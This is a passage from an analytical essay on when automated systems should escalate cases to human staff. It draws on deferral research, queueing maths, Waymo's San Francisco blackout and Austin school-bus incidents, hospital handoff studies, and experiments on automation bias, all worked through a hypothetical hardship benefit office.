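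The paper's own method starts from an expert whose answer is marked right or wrong in every training record, and estimates how often each other option fails when that expert is right and when that expert is wrong. If the expert is wrong 20% of the time, and another option fails in 60% of those cases and 10% of the rest, that option's overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. On a fact-checking task and a task with sensitive data, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested, though these results come from development data. The method needs each expert's unaided answer on every training case. Those answers are easy to collect from a program, but few offices could ask every caseworker to decide the same thousands of claims.

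### Limiting missed requests for help

Some organizations care less about the average loss than about the cases in which help was available and nobody asked for it. Kiyani and colleagues define the missed-support error as:

*P*(agent acts alone | help would have improved the result)

The organization sets a maximum failure rate, say 10%, and the agent asks staff for help as seldom as it can while staying under that rate. The best policy is to ask whenever the chance that help would improve the result is above some threshold.

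An agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have improved its answer. The researchers' algorithm therefore asks for help in a small random share of the cases below the threshold. If help proves useful in one of these checks, the threshold falls and the agent asks more often. If help proves useful in a case above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly. Because the random checks are rare, the algorithm gives them extra weight, so at a checking rate of 5%, each check counts as 20 cases.

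Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. In all four, the method asked for help much less often than the model did when it decided for itself, with a similar or lower missed-support error. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at judging when to ask.

The method suits helpers who are rarely wrong, such as a database. It is riskier with caseworkers, because for tasks with a right answer, Kiyani and colleagues count help as useful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but don't subtract the cases where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Among 100 employees with no income figure, a staff review would correct nine wrong payments and wrongly refuse nine eligible people. Among 100 self-employed claimants, it would correct 45 and wrongly refuse five.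 An office that sent staff only the self-employed claims would miss nine of the 54 useful reviews, or 17%. To cut that to 10%, it would also have to send 40% of the employees' claims, at a loss of £43 each. The researchers mention that their yes-or-no measure could be replaced by one of how much help adds. An office would need that version, with harm counted as negative.

Learning to Ask limits the number of requests for help but not the number of cases that need help and don't get it. Strategic Decision Support limits those missed cases and lets the number of requests vary. An office with a fixed number of caseworkers can't guarantee both limits in a week when many more claims than usual need help.

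### How many cases staff can take

Suppose the hardship office sends all 12 claims to staff, who have time for 15 a week. That sounds like plenty of room. But claims don't arrive evenly, and some take much longer than others. The simplest queue formula gives the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its review:

Average time = 1 ÷ (reviews staff can do per week − claims that arrive per week)

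This is 1 ÷ (15 − 12), or a third of a week. The formula assumes a single queue with one reviewer, claims that arrive independently of one another, and review times that vary widely around their average.

| Claims sent to staff per week | Average time per claim | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 weeks | 4 |
| 13 | 0.5 weeks | 6.5 |
| 14 | 1 week | 14 |
| 14.4 | 1.67 weeks | 24 |
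| 24 | Keeps rising | Grows by 9 a week |

If claims rise 20% to 14.4 a week, each one takes five times as long to go from arrival to completed review, even though staff can still review more claims than they receive. Caseworkers can't use idle hours on a quiet day to review claims that haven't arrived yet, and the closer they are to full capacity, the fewer quiet days they have to catch up.

The cost of a review therefore depends on how busy staff are. Each extra claim waits its turn and also delays the claims behind it. Under the same formula, one more claim adds 15 ÷ (15 − arrivals)² weeks of waiting across the whole queue, which is 1.7 weeks when 12 claims arrive each week and about 42 weeks when 14.4 do. If each week of waiting costs a claimant £10, the added delay costs £17 at the lower rate and more than £400 at the higher one. The average review saves £21, so the office should stop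 sending average claims once arrivals reach about 12.3 a week. Reviewing a self-employed claim saves £85, so these are worth sending until arrivals reach about 13.7 a week. A deferral rule with a fixed £25 fee will keep sending claims well above that rate.

Now suppose the payroll database fails and no search finds anything. The office writes to all 120 claimants, 24 don't reply, and staff receive 24 claims a week with time for 15. The backlog grows by nine claims a week, reaching 36 extra claims after a four-week fault. Once the fault is fixed, staff have time for three extra claims a week, so clearing those 36 takes another 12 weeks. The office can avoid this if it knows who is self-employed. Twelve of the 24 claims would be from employees, whom it should pay by default, and staff have time for the other 12.

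A database fault also breaks the formula's assumption that claims arrive independently, because a single fault sends many claims to staff at once. In San Francisco, a single cause likewise sent many cases from a fleet of driverless cars to staff at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had several hundred cars in the affected area. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that a car that has sent a request waits until a person answers, which usually happens promptly (Waymo, 2026).

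The city's transport agency also filed an account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
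| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stationary Waymo car; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had causes other than the queue for staff, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the queue's effect. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

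Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and attributes the delays to a backlog caused by a "concentrated spike" in requests. Most crossings evidently went well. But unlike a hardship claim waiting in a queue, a car waiting at a junction blocks traffic, including other robotaxis, so each slow answer could make things worse for the next car.

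A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which city dispatchers called 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA says that they spent most of this time on hold, and that one call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had had similar trouble during an emergency the previous June, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

Two months after the blackout, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. If every car were on the road, each could have about 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour. That may be ample on an ordinary day, when a request takes an agent seconds, but not when hundreds of cars in one city send the same question at once.

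These figures don't show how many agents were available on the day of the blackout, when the fleet was smaller. They are also out of date. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company, puts the fleet at more than 4,000 cars. Outsiders can't calculate how busy the agents are without knowing how often the cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey but that, according to him, none disclosed how often remote staff step in.

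Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for such events, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

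Waymo's fix mainly reduces the number of questions. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context, so fewer need to ask. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. When many cases lack the same fact, it makes sense for somebody to find it once and share it. If the payroll feed fails, for example, the hardship office should ask the tax authority about the fault before it writes to 120 claimants.

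The company says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked during smaller outages. If each car asks when in doubt, a fleet of a few dozen creates little work for staff, but the number of cars that may ask at once grows with the fleet. An organization should therefore reassess its escalation rule when it expands, even if its system has become more accurate.

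More staff would also have helped, but it isn't clear how many Waymo has added. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase capacity.

### Tired staff

A long queue can also make staff less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. One case proves little, but research on attention has long found that accuracy declines during long, repetitive work. Most deferral rules assume that a person is as reliable at the end of a shift as at the start.

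Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, keeps count of the cases a person has handled. They assume that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = *b* + (*h* − *b*) ÷ [1 + *e*^(*k*(*n* − *m*))]

Here *h* is the person's best accuracy and *b* is the lowest it falls to. The number of cases handled so far is *n*, accuracy is halfway from *h* to *b* after *m* cases, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. The constant *e* is about 2.718. In one of the researchers' curves, *h* is 100%, *b* is 70% and *k* is 0.1. If *m* is 30 cases, the person is about 92% accurate after 20 cases, 85% after 30 and 78% after 40.

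The hardship office's break-even error rate is 14.8%, so on this curve a caseworker should stop receiving average claims after about 30. The caseworker could keep receiving self-employed claims for longer, because their break-even error rate is 31%. FALCON learns this kind of trade-off by trial and error. It may give the system a moderately hard case early to keep the person fresh for harder ones, and it keeps the total number of cases sent to staff between a lower and an upper limit.

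On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than earlier deferral methods at every level of coverage tested. It also worked for people whose fatigue followed curves that weren't in its training data. But all these people were simulated, using the same family of curves that the method was designed for. The model also leaves out recovery during a session, so the results don't show whether a rest break would work as well as a more sophisticated deferral rule.

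Two driverless vehicle companies rely on simpler measures. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey that tired agents can log out at any time and that its software then reassigns their work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), which the senator published with Waymo's letter, describes 12-hour shifts at the driverless truck company Aurora, with fatigue training and breaks away from the workstation. The capacity lost to breaks matters most during a surge, when everyone else is busy too. An office that cancels breaks may get through more cases for an hour or two but then make more mistakes, some of which will return to the queue as appeals.

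### Surge plans and time-outs

A surge plan should start from a measurement that changes before people complain, such as the number of requests in the past ten minutes or the share of them about the same missing value. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests had risen well above normal. By then many cars were waiting, and stopping new rides didn't clear the streets. The city received most of its reports over the next two hours.

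Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a plan that begins earlier. In its letter to the senator, published with Interiano's, it says it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are too busy, it can offer fewer cars, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Offering fewer cars is the most dependable of these during a citywide emergency, because extra staff may be slow to arrive and the other centre may be busy too. The hardship office can't turn claimants away that way, so it needs caseworkers from other teams who already know how to do the reviews.

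The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated shortly after the blackout that poor sorting of requests might have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately would not account for this. For the hardship office, a claimant who faces eviction on Friday should go ahead of one who has asked for help with next month's rent. Staff also need to drop questions that no longer require an answer. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent replies.

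San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets and to test them with the city in exercises. An exercise could show, for example, whether the hotline can handle about 30 calls in five hours. Waymo and the city instead learned this during a real emergency.

Each request needs a time-out, after which the system stops waiting and does something else. The time-out should depend on how much longer the wait is likely to be. If a week's delay costs a claimant £10 and a review saves £21, the office should stop waiting once the rest of the wait is likely to exceed 2.1 weeks. If staff do 15 reviews a week, that is about 31 reviews, including the claimant's own. The office can check the queue on the day the claim arrives and pay at once if it is too long. A limit based on how long the claim has already waited would be worse, because it could remove a claim that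 was next in line.

If staff don't answer in time, the system's next action has to be safe without their help. Interiano writes that if nobody answers an Aurora truck, it should do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Smith has argued for years that the industry's technical standard should set minimum requirements for a safe state, so that stopping in a live traffic lane would not qualify. Stopping can be unsafe even when it looks cautious, as it was when the waiting cars in San Francisco stood on a road that an ambulance crew needed.

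## Handing the case over, and the errors staff then make

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (hinged stop signs) out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road.

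According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a robotaxi sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car drove past the bus, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

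The robotaxi's software escalated correctly. It identified the fact its decision depended on, kept the car still while that fact was missing, and sent the question to a person. The handoff failed because the person gave a wrong answer and the process let the car act on it immediately.

Nobody has yet established why the agent answered "No". The investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report may not appear before early 2027. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or saw an out-of-date picture. The licence is not an obvious explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, and it is the half of Waymo's remote agents who work abroad who need only a local licence. Nor is an out-of-date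 picture, because Waymo gives a typical delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, and the robotaxi had already been standing there while three cars went by. A network fault could still have caused a much longer delay.

A month before the incident on East Oltorf Street, Waymo had recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's notice to the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on before its signals were off. Waymo had finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident. Nothing in the notice suggests that the correction would keep a car from acting on a wrong answer from staff.

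In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents happened after that correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA still has to find out what caused the later incidents, so it isn't clear how many began with a wrong remote answer.

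### A closed question with no "can't tell"

The robotaxi's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" is correct if either part is false. But a hurried person might also answer "no" after seeing a school bus and failing to see its lights, perhaps because of glare or a poor camera angle.

The NTSB hasn't said which answers the agent could choose from. If the only choices were "Yes" and "No", an agent who couldn't see the signals had to guess or leave the car waiting. To illustrate with invented figures how much damage such guesses can do, suppose robotaxis send this question 1,000 times, always when their own cameras suggest a 90% chance that the signals are on. Agents can see the signals in 900 of these cases and always answer those correctly. In the other 100 they guess, and are equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No".

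| | Signals on (900 cases) | Signals off (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see, and answers correctly | 810 "Yes" | 90 "No" |
| Agent can't see, and guesses "Yes" | 45 | 5 |
| Agent can't see, and guesses "No" | 45 | 5 |

These agents are right 95% of the time, but 45 of their 140 "No" answers (32%) are wrong. With a "can't tell" button, they would answer "No" only 90 times, always correctly, and the car could stay where it was in the 100 cases where they couldn't see. Real agents also make mistakes about things they can see, so the button wouldn't remove every wrong "No".

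A second agent would not help much if both agents looked at the same poor picture. The car would need to send a different camera view or ask again a few seconds later.

It would also help to ask what the agent can see instead of asking for a conclusion. "Are any red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" are harder to misread than the combined question, and an agent can answer one even when unsure about the other.

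The hardship office could make the same mistake by asking a caseworker, "Was her income under £1,000?" A "No" might mean the claimant earned more than that, or the caseworker found no payslip. The form should have separate answers for "over the limit", "under the limit" and "can't tell". It also needs one for "the question doesn't fit this case", which a caseworker could use if the claimant's March payslip covered two months' work.

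### When the answer conflicts with the system's own evidence

In the example above, a "No" should lower the estimated chance that the signals are on from 90% to 32%, but a system that treats the answer as final lowers it to zero.

Of the 140 "No" answers, 95 are right and 45 are wrong, so the car should drive on after a "No" only if passing a loading school bus is less than about 2.1 times (95 ÷ 45) as bad as waiting for no reason. It is far worse than that, so the car should stay put.

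All seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says its remote staff give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Markey's office says the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances, and the doubt seems fair. A car can reject advice to drive through a wall because its sensors detect the wall. But it requests help with a bus's signals because its sensor data is inconclusive, so it has much less evidence with which to reject a wrong answer.

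The robotaxi did have some evidence, though, since it had stopped for the bus in the first place. One way to use that evidence is for the car to accept a "Yes" immediately, because that only keeps it waiting, but to require something more before it acts on a "No", such as a clear view of the folded stop arms.

The objection to extra checks is that they cause delay, and waiting robotaxis blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout. Requiring a second answer to every question would also double the staff's work. The requirement therefore suits questions where a wrong answer could injure somebody and the wait is short. A question about a stopped school bus meets both conditions, because a mistake could injure a child and the bus will soon drive away.

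Office staff often have better evidence than the system. Suppose the payroll database shows £1,340 for March, and a caseworker who has phoned the employer enters £900. The system should show her both figures, ask which source she used, and accept her answer if she has the authority to settle the matter. Keeping its own figure would make asking her pointless, and simply replacing £1,340 with £900 would lose the sign that something might be wrong.

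### What to hand over

Staff who receive only a question can't judge the consequences of their answer. The table shows what a fuller handoff might contain for a hardship claim and for a stopped robotaxi. The robotaxi entries are suggestions and don't describe Waymo's software.

| Part of the handoff | Hardship claim | Robotaxi facing a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| The missing value | Take-home pay for March 2026 | Whether the red lights are flashing or a stop arm is out |
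| Why it matters | Under £1,000, the claimant is eligible | If either is true, the car must stay stopped |
| What the system has tried | Two payroll searches, a letter and a reminder; no reply | Two cameras, both with a partial view |
| Sources | February payslip, bank statement, notes of earlier visits | Live video and a recording of the past ten seconds |
| Deadline | Friday 1 May | None while the bus is loading |
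| Default | Pay | Stay stopped |
| Authority of the person who receives it | May estimate income; may not change the limit | May report what they see; may not order the car to move |
| What the answer applies to | This claim, for this month | This bus, at this stop |

The sources should be originals, as with any income figure on file, and each one needs a timestamp. Robotaxi companies reported average one-way delays between car and staff of 100 to 300 milliseconds to Senator Markey's office, with worst cases of 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. These delays are short compared with the seconds a person takes to read a question and look at a video. A bus can put out its stop arms in those seconds, so the car should check that nothing has changed before it acts on the answer. In a benefit office, the facts can change over days, as when a payslip arrives while the claim is waiting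 for a caseworker.

Organizations differ widely in how much authority they give the person who receives the case. Waymo's remote agents only advise, and a separate team, based entirely in the US, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of crashes. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. A handoff should state what the recipient may and may not do. Otherwise, a caseworker may send a claim back because she doesn't know she can estimate an income, or she may waive the income limit without the authority to do so, and somebody will later have to reverse her decision.

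The last row of the table, on what the answer applies to, is easy to forget because most cases seem to concern only themselves. During a blackout, applying one answer about dark traffic signals to a whole region saves staff much work. But if the system had applied the "No" from Austin to every robotaxi that met the same bus that morning, it would have repeated the mistake. It is safer to start with the narrowest scope. If staff want an answer to cover other cases, such as a ruling that one employer's payslips always run a month late, the record needs an expiry date and the name of someone entitled to make that ruling.

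### Structured handoffs in hospitals

The best evidence for using a fixed format comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. The letters of the I-PASS format stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. In a study published in 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS with trainee doctors in children's medicine at nine hospitals. They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the hospitals adopted it.

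| For every 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries from care that were preventable | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that were not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which is some evidence that the hospitals weren't just treating easier patients in the second period. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

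The reduction was statistically significant at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so other improvements made in the same months could explain part of the reduction. The hospitals also trained their doctors, had senior staff observe handoffs and ran a publicity campaign, and the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of these measures.

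In a 2023 study, 32 hospitals of different kinds adopted I-PASS, and reports of handoff-related harm fell by nearly half. Those reports came from the doctors themselves, and people who have just learned a new method may be inclined to think it works. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier study's.

Both studies are about doctors handing cases over to other doctors. Software can't notice when the recipient looks puzzled, and it rarely has a doctor's sense of which details are alarming, so a handoff format may matter more when the sender is a program. This is a guess that neither study tests.

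Synthesis is probably the part most worth copying. If the agent in Michigan had been required to write "school bus, no flashing lights, no stop arm", doing so might have prompted the agent to look again. The car's software could also have compared each part of the reply with its own images, which it can't do with a bare "No".

### Automation bias, and what happens when the system withholds its view

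Designers often want to send staff the system's best guess along with the case, but even a well-formatted handoff can include a wrong guess. Staff may follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Research on deferral rules usually assumes that staff who don't see a guess will decide as they would without the system.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in nine US states. Each treated nine on-screen cases drawn from the records of 45 real patients hospitalized with severe breathing trouble. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination, or none, and each disease has its own standard treatment.

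The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. In the other six, a program scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. Three of those six cases had at least one score that the researchers had marked as harmful, usually because it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each harmful score, but still saw the patient's other scores.

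The results below cover only the diseases with harmful scores.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | Unnecessary treatments, among patients who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Harmful scores visible | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Harmful scores hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong scores led the clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more needed ones. Hiding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 11 more went without it than when there was no AI. The researchers note that missing a treatment may well be more dangerous for these patients than giving an unnecessary one.

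The margins of error are wide, and the 62%, for instance, could plausibly be anything from 47% to 75%. In a test that allowed for differences between patients and between clinicians, the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy (55% against 62%) was not. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so practice or loss of interest could explain part of the difference between those cases and the ones with AI. The order doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups that had AI, which missed treatments about equally often.

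Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the program showed no score for a disease, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Another possibility is that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily and kept clinicians from considering the others. The clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the program "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a one-off warning evidently isn't enough.

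Experience with such tools may help. Among clinicians who had used them at work, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the program hid its scores, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more doctors, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

The filter in this experiment was better than a real one could be, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong score. They also hid a few correct scores, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real system would leave some wrong scores visible, so staff would face both problems at once.

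For the hardship office, a missed treatment corresponds to a wrong refusal. Its caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of the eligible claimants they see, and a review costs £69 on average, including mistakes, compared with £90 for paying by default. Suppose a message that the system has deferred makes caseworkers more likely to refuse:

| Wrong refusals among eligible claimants | Average cost of a review, with mistakes |
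|---|---|
| 10%, as the office assumed | £69 |
| 13.5%, if they rise by about a third, as the missed treatments did | £81 |
| 21%, if they rise by 11 percentage points, as the missed treatments did | £107.50 |

Above 16%, the office would do better to pay everyone by default and send no cases to staff. The experiment can't settle which row is closest, because caseworkers differ from clinicians and refusing a payment differs from leaving an infection untreated. But an office that measured its caseworkers' accuracy before introducing the system could easily misjudge whether escalation is worthwhile.

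### Telling staff that the system deferred, and showing its guess

An earlier paper, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that telling people that an AI had deferred improved their decisions. The experiment used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal because wind or heat set off the shutter. A program sorted the photographs and deferred the hardest ones. The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 deferred photographs each: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess and 20 with both.

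| | Without the AI's guess | With the AI's guess |
|---|---|---|
| No note about deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Note that the AI deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the paper's averages. The note raised accuracy by about 3 points and the guess lowered it by about 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant. The researchers think people who saw the note expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

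The guess did harm because wrong guesses lowered people's accuracy more than right ones raised it. With no note about deferral, a right guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the program on the photographs it got right, so fewer of them had a wrong answer to correct. They were also more than twice as likely to follow the guess when they felt unsure.

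These two numbers give a rough break-even point. If *r* is the share of deferred cases in which the guess is right, showing it helps when:

5.1 × *r* > 8.7 × (1 − *r*)

So *r* has to be above 63%. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the program was right on exactly half of them. Across all the photographs it deferred, it was right 58% of the time, which is still too low. It was right 98% of the time on the photographs it did not defer, and a manager who looked only at that figure would surely have shown staff the guess.

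Paying by default is right for 70% of the hardship office's incomplete claims but only 50% of those from self-employed people, which are the ones worth sending to staff. By the same calculation, telling caseworkers that the system would pay helps slightly with the average claim but does harm with claims from self-employed people. The 63% figure comes from photographs of zebras and won't apply to benefit claims, so an office would have to measure its own figure on the cases that reach staff.

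Bondi and colleagues found that a note about deferral made people more accurate, while clinicians in the later study missed more treatments after seeing one. Jabbour and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the program left visible. For the photographs, it gave either its whole answer or none, but for the patients it hid one score and left others on the screen, and the clinicians seem to have read meaning into the missing score. The studies also differed in their participants and in their comparisons, since everyone in the Serengeti study knew that an AI was involved even when no message appeared. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

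An escalated benefit claim is usually closer to the clinicians' situation. The system may have confirmed the claimant's identity, address and savings and left only the income blank. A caseworker who sees the other three confirmed could mistake the blank for a failed check.

### When most of the queue is of one kind

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases staff see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung, but when the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing one. In a separate test on galaxy images, the researchers made one kind of galaxy scarce in the training data, and that kind made up about 90% of the cases deferred by two of the three methods.

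They then tested how such a queue affects people. Each of the 226 participants sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without being told whether they were right. One group saw an even split, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. The pictures for all three groups came from the same pool.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Smooth galaxies sorted correctly |
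|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worst on smooth galaxies when nearly all the galaxies they saw were smooth, and the researchers report the same pattern for non-smooth galaxies. Accuracy didn't change between the start and the end of the session, so tiredness is an unlikely cause.

This is the opposite of the better-known effect in airport and breast cancer screening, where people tend to miss things that are rare. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students in a multiple-choice exam who have answered "B" five times in a row and begin to doubt themselves. In the lopsided groups, the longer someone had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result and don't regard it as proof.

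An organization therefore can't assume it knows which mistakes a lopsided queue will produce. If nine out of ten claims that reach the hardship office's caseworkers come from eligible people, a caseworker might start refusing some because so many approvals in a row feel wrong, or she might stop looking for the ineligible ones. The office's best rule, which sends staff only the self-employed claims, happens to avoid this problem because half of those claimants are eligible. Remote robotaxi staff may still face it. If almost every question about a school bus was about a parked bus with its signals off, they would get into the habit of answering "No". Nothing the NTSB has published so far shows that this happened in Austin.

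Pesenti and colleagues propose telling staff that their cases may be unevenly mixed and designing deferral rules that account for the effect, but they tested neither remedy. An office could also balance the queue by adding some ordinary claims, but each would cost £25, and participants in the balanced group still got more than a quarter of the smooth galaxies wrong.

### What to show staff when a value is missing

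None of these three experiments involved a missing fact in the sense used here. The clinicians had everything they needed for a diagnosis, and the volunteers had the whole photograph. Neither group could ask for more information, such as another picture. The programs deferred cases they were likely to get wrong, without giving a reason.

A handoff that reads "March income missing, two searches failed, no reply to letter" instead of "the model defers to you" might prevent the mistake that the clinicians seem to have made, because staff would be less likely to read the lack of an answer as a judgment on the case. It might also make matters worse, if caseworkers take an unanswered letter as a sign that the claimant is hiding something. Only an experiment with real handoffs could settle whether it helps.

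Even so, there is more reason to hide the system's guess from staff when a value is missing than when a case is merely difficult. A program that analyzes an X-ray may detect something a doctor overlooked. Without an income figure, though, a system can use only the fact that 70% of similar claimants are eligible. Its recommendation to "pay" restates that average as advice about one person, so it gives staff no information beyond the average itself.

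The office could instead tell caseworkers the group's average. A caseworker who knows that most people in this position turn out to be eligible has a reason not to treat the blank as a failed check. But she might also rely on the average and stop reading the file, and none of the experiments tested this.

The default is harder to hide, because staff need to know what will happen at the deadline. The office can word it as a policy that applies to everybody, such as "We pay every claim of this kind that we can't settle in time," so the caseworker can't infer anything from it about this claimant.

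If the office wants staff to see the system's guess, the caseworker could record her own decision and her source first. The software would then show the guess, and a disagreement would prompt a second look. This is also untested here, and seeing the guess afterward could still lead her to abandon a correct decision.

An ordinary claim form would be the closest match to the clinicians' cases without AI. The income box would read "Asked, no reply", with the log of searches beside it, and the other boxes would show their figures without ticks. The caseworker would have everything she needs to decide the claim, and she would not be told that a system had declined to decide it.

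## Deciding when nobody can supply the value in time

A caseworker may not be able to find the missing figure either. The claimant's employer may have closed, a self-employed plumber may have kept no invoices, or the month the figure covers may not be over. The hardship office still has to settle the claim. It can wait, make a decision it can undo later, use a proxy (a related figure it has), or apply its default.

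### Waiting, and deciding for now

Waiting makes sense when the value will exist by a known date and the delay costs less than deciding without it. Suppose again that each week of delay costs a claimant £10. A staff review of a self-employed person's claim costs £65, including the cost of mistakes, so the office should wait up to six weeks for a figure that is sure to arrive. For an employee it should wait no more than three weeks, because paying her by default has an expected loss of only £30. But the £10 is an average, and someone who faces eviction on Friday can't wait at all. If there is no known date, an office that keeps waiting has in effect refused the claim without giving the claimant a decision to appeal against.

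A provisional decision takes effect now, and the office looks at it again on a set date. Its value depends on how much of a mistake the office can undo. For the average incomplete claim, paying provisionally is better than a £69 staff review if the office can later recover more than 23% of wrongly paid money. For self-employed claimants the figure is 57%, because half of those payments would be wrong. These calculations leave out the hardship that recovery usually causes someone on a low income. Paying £100 now and the rest after the review would leave less to recover.

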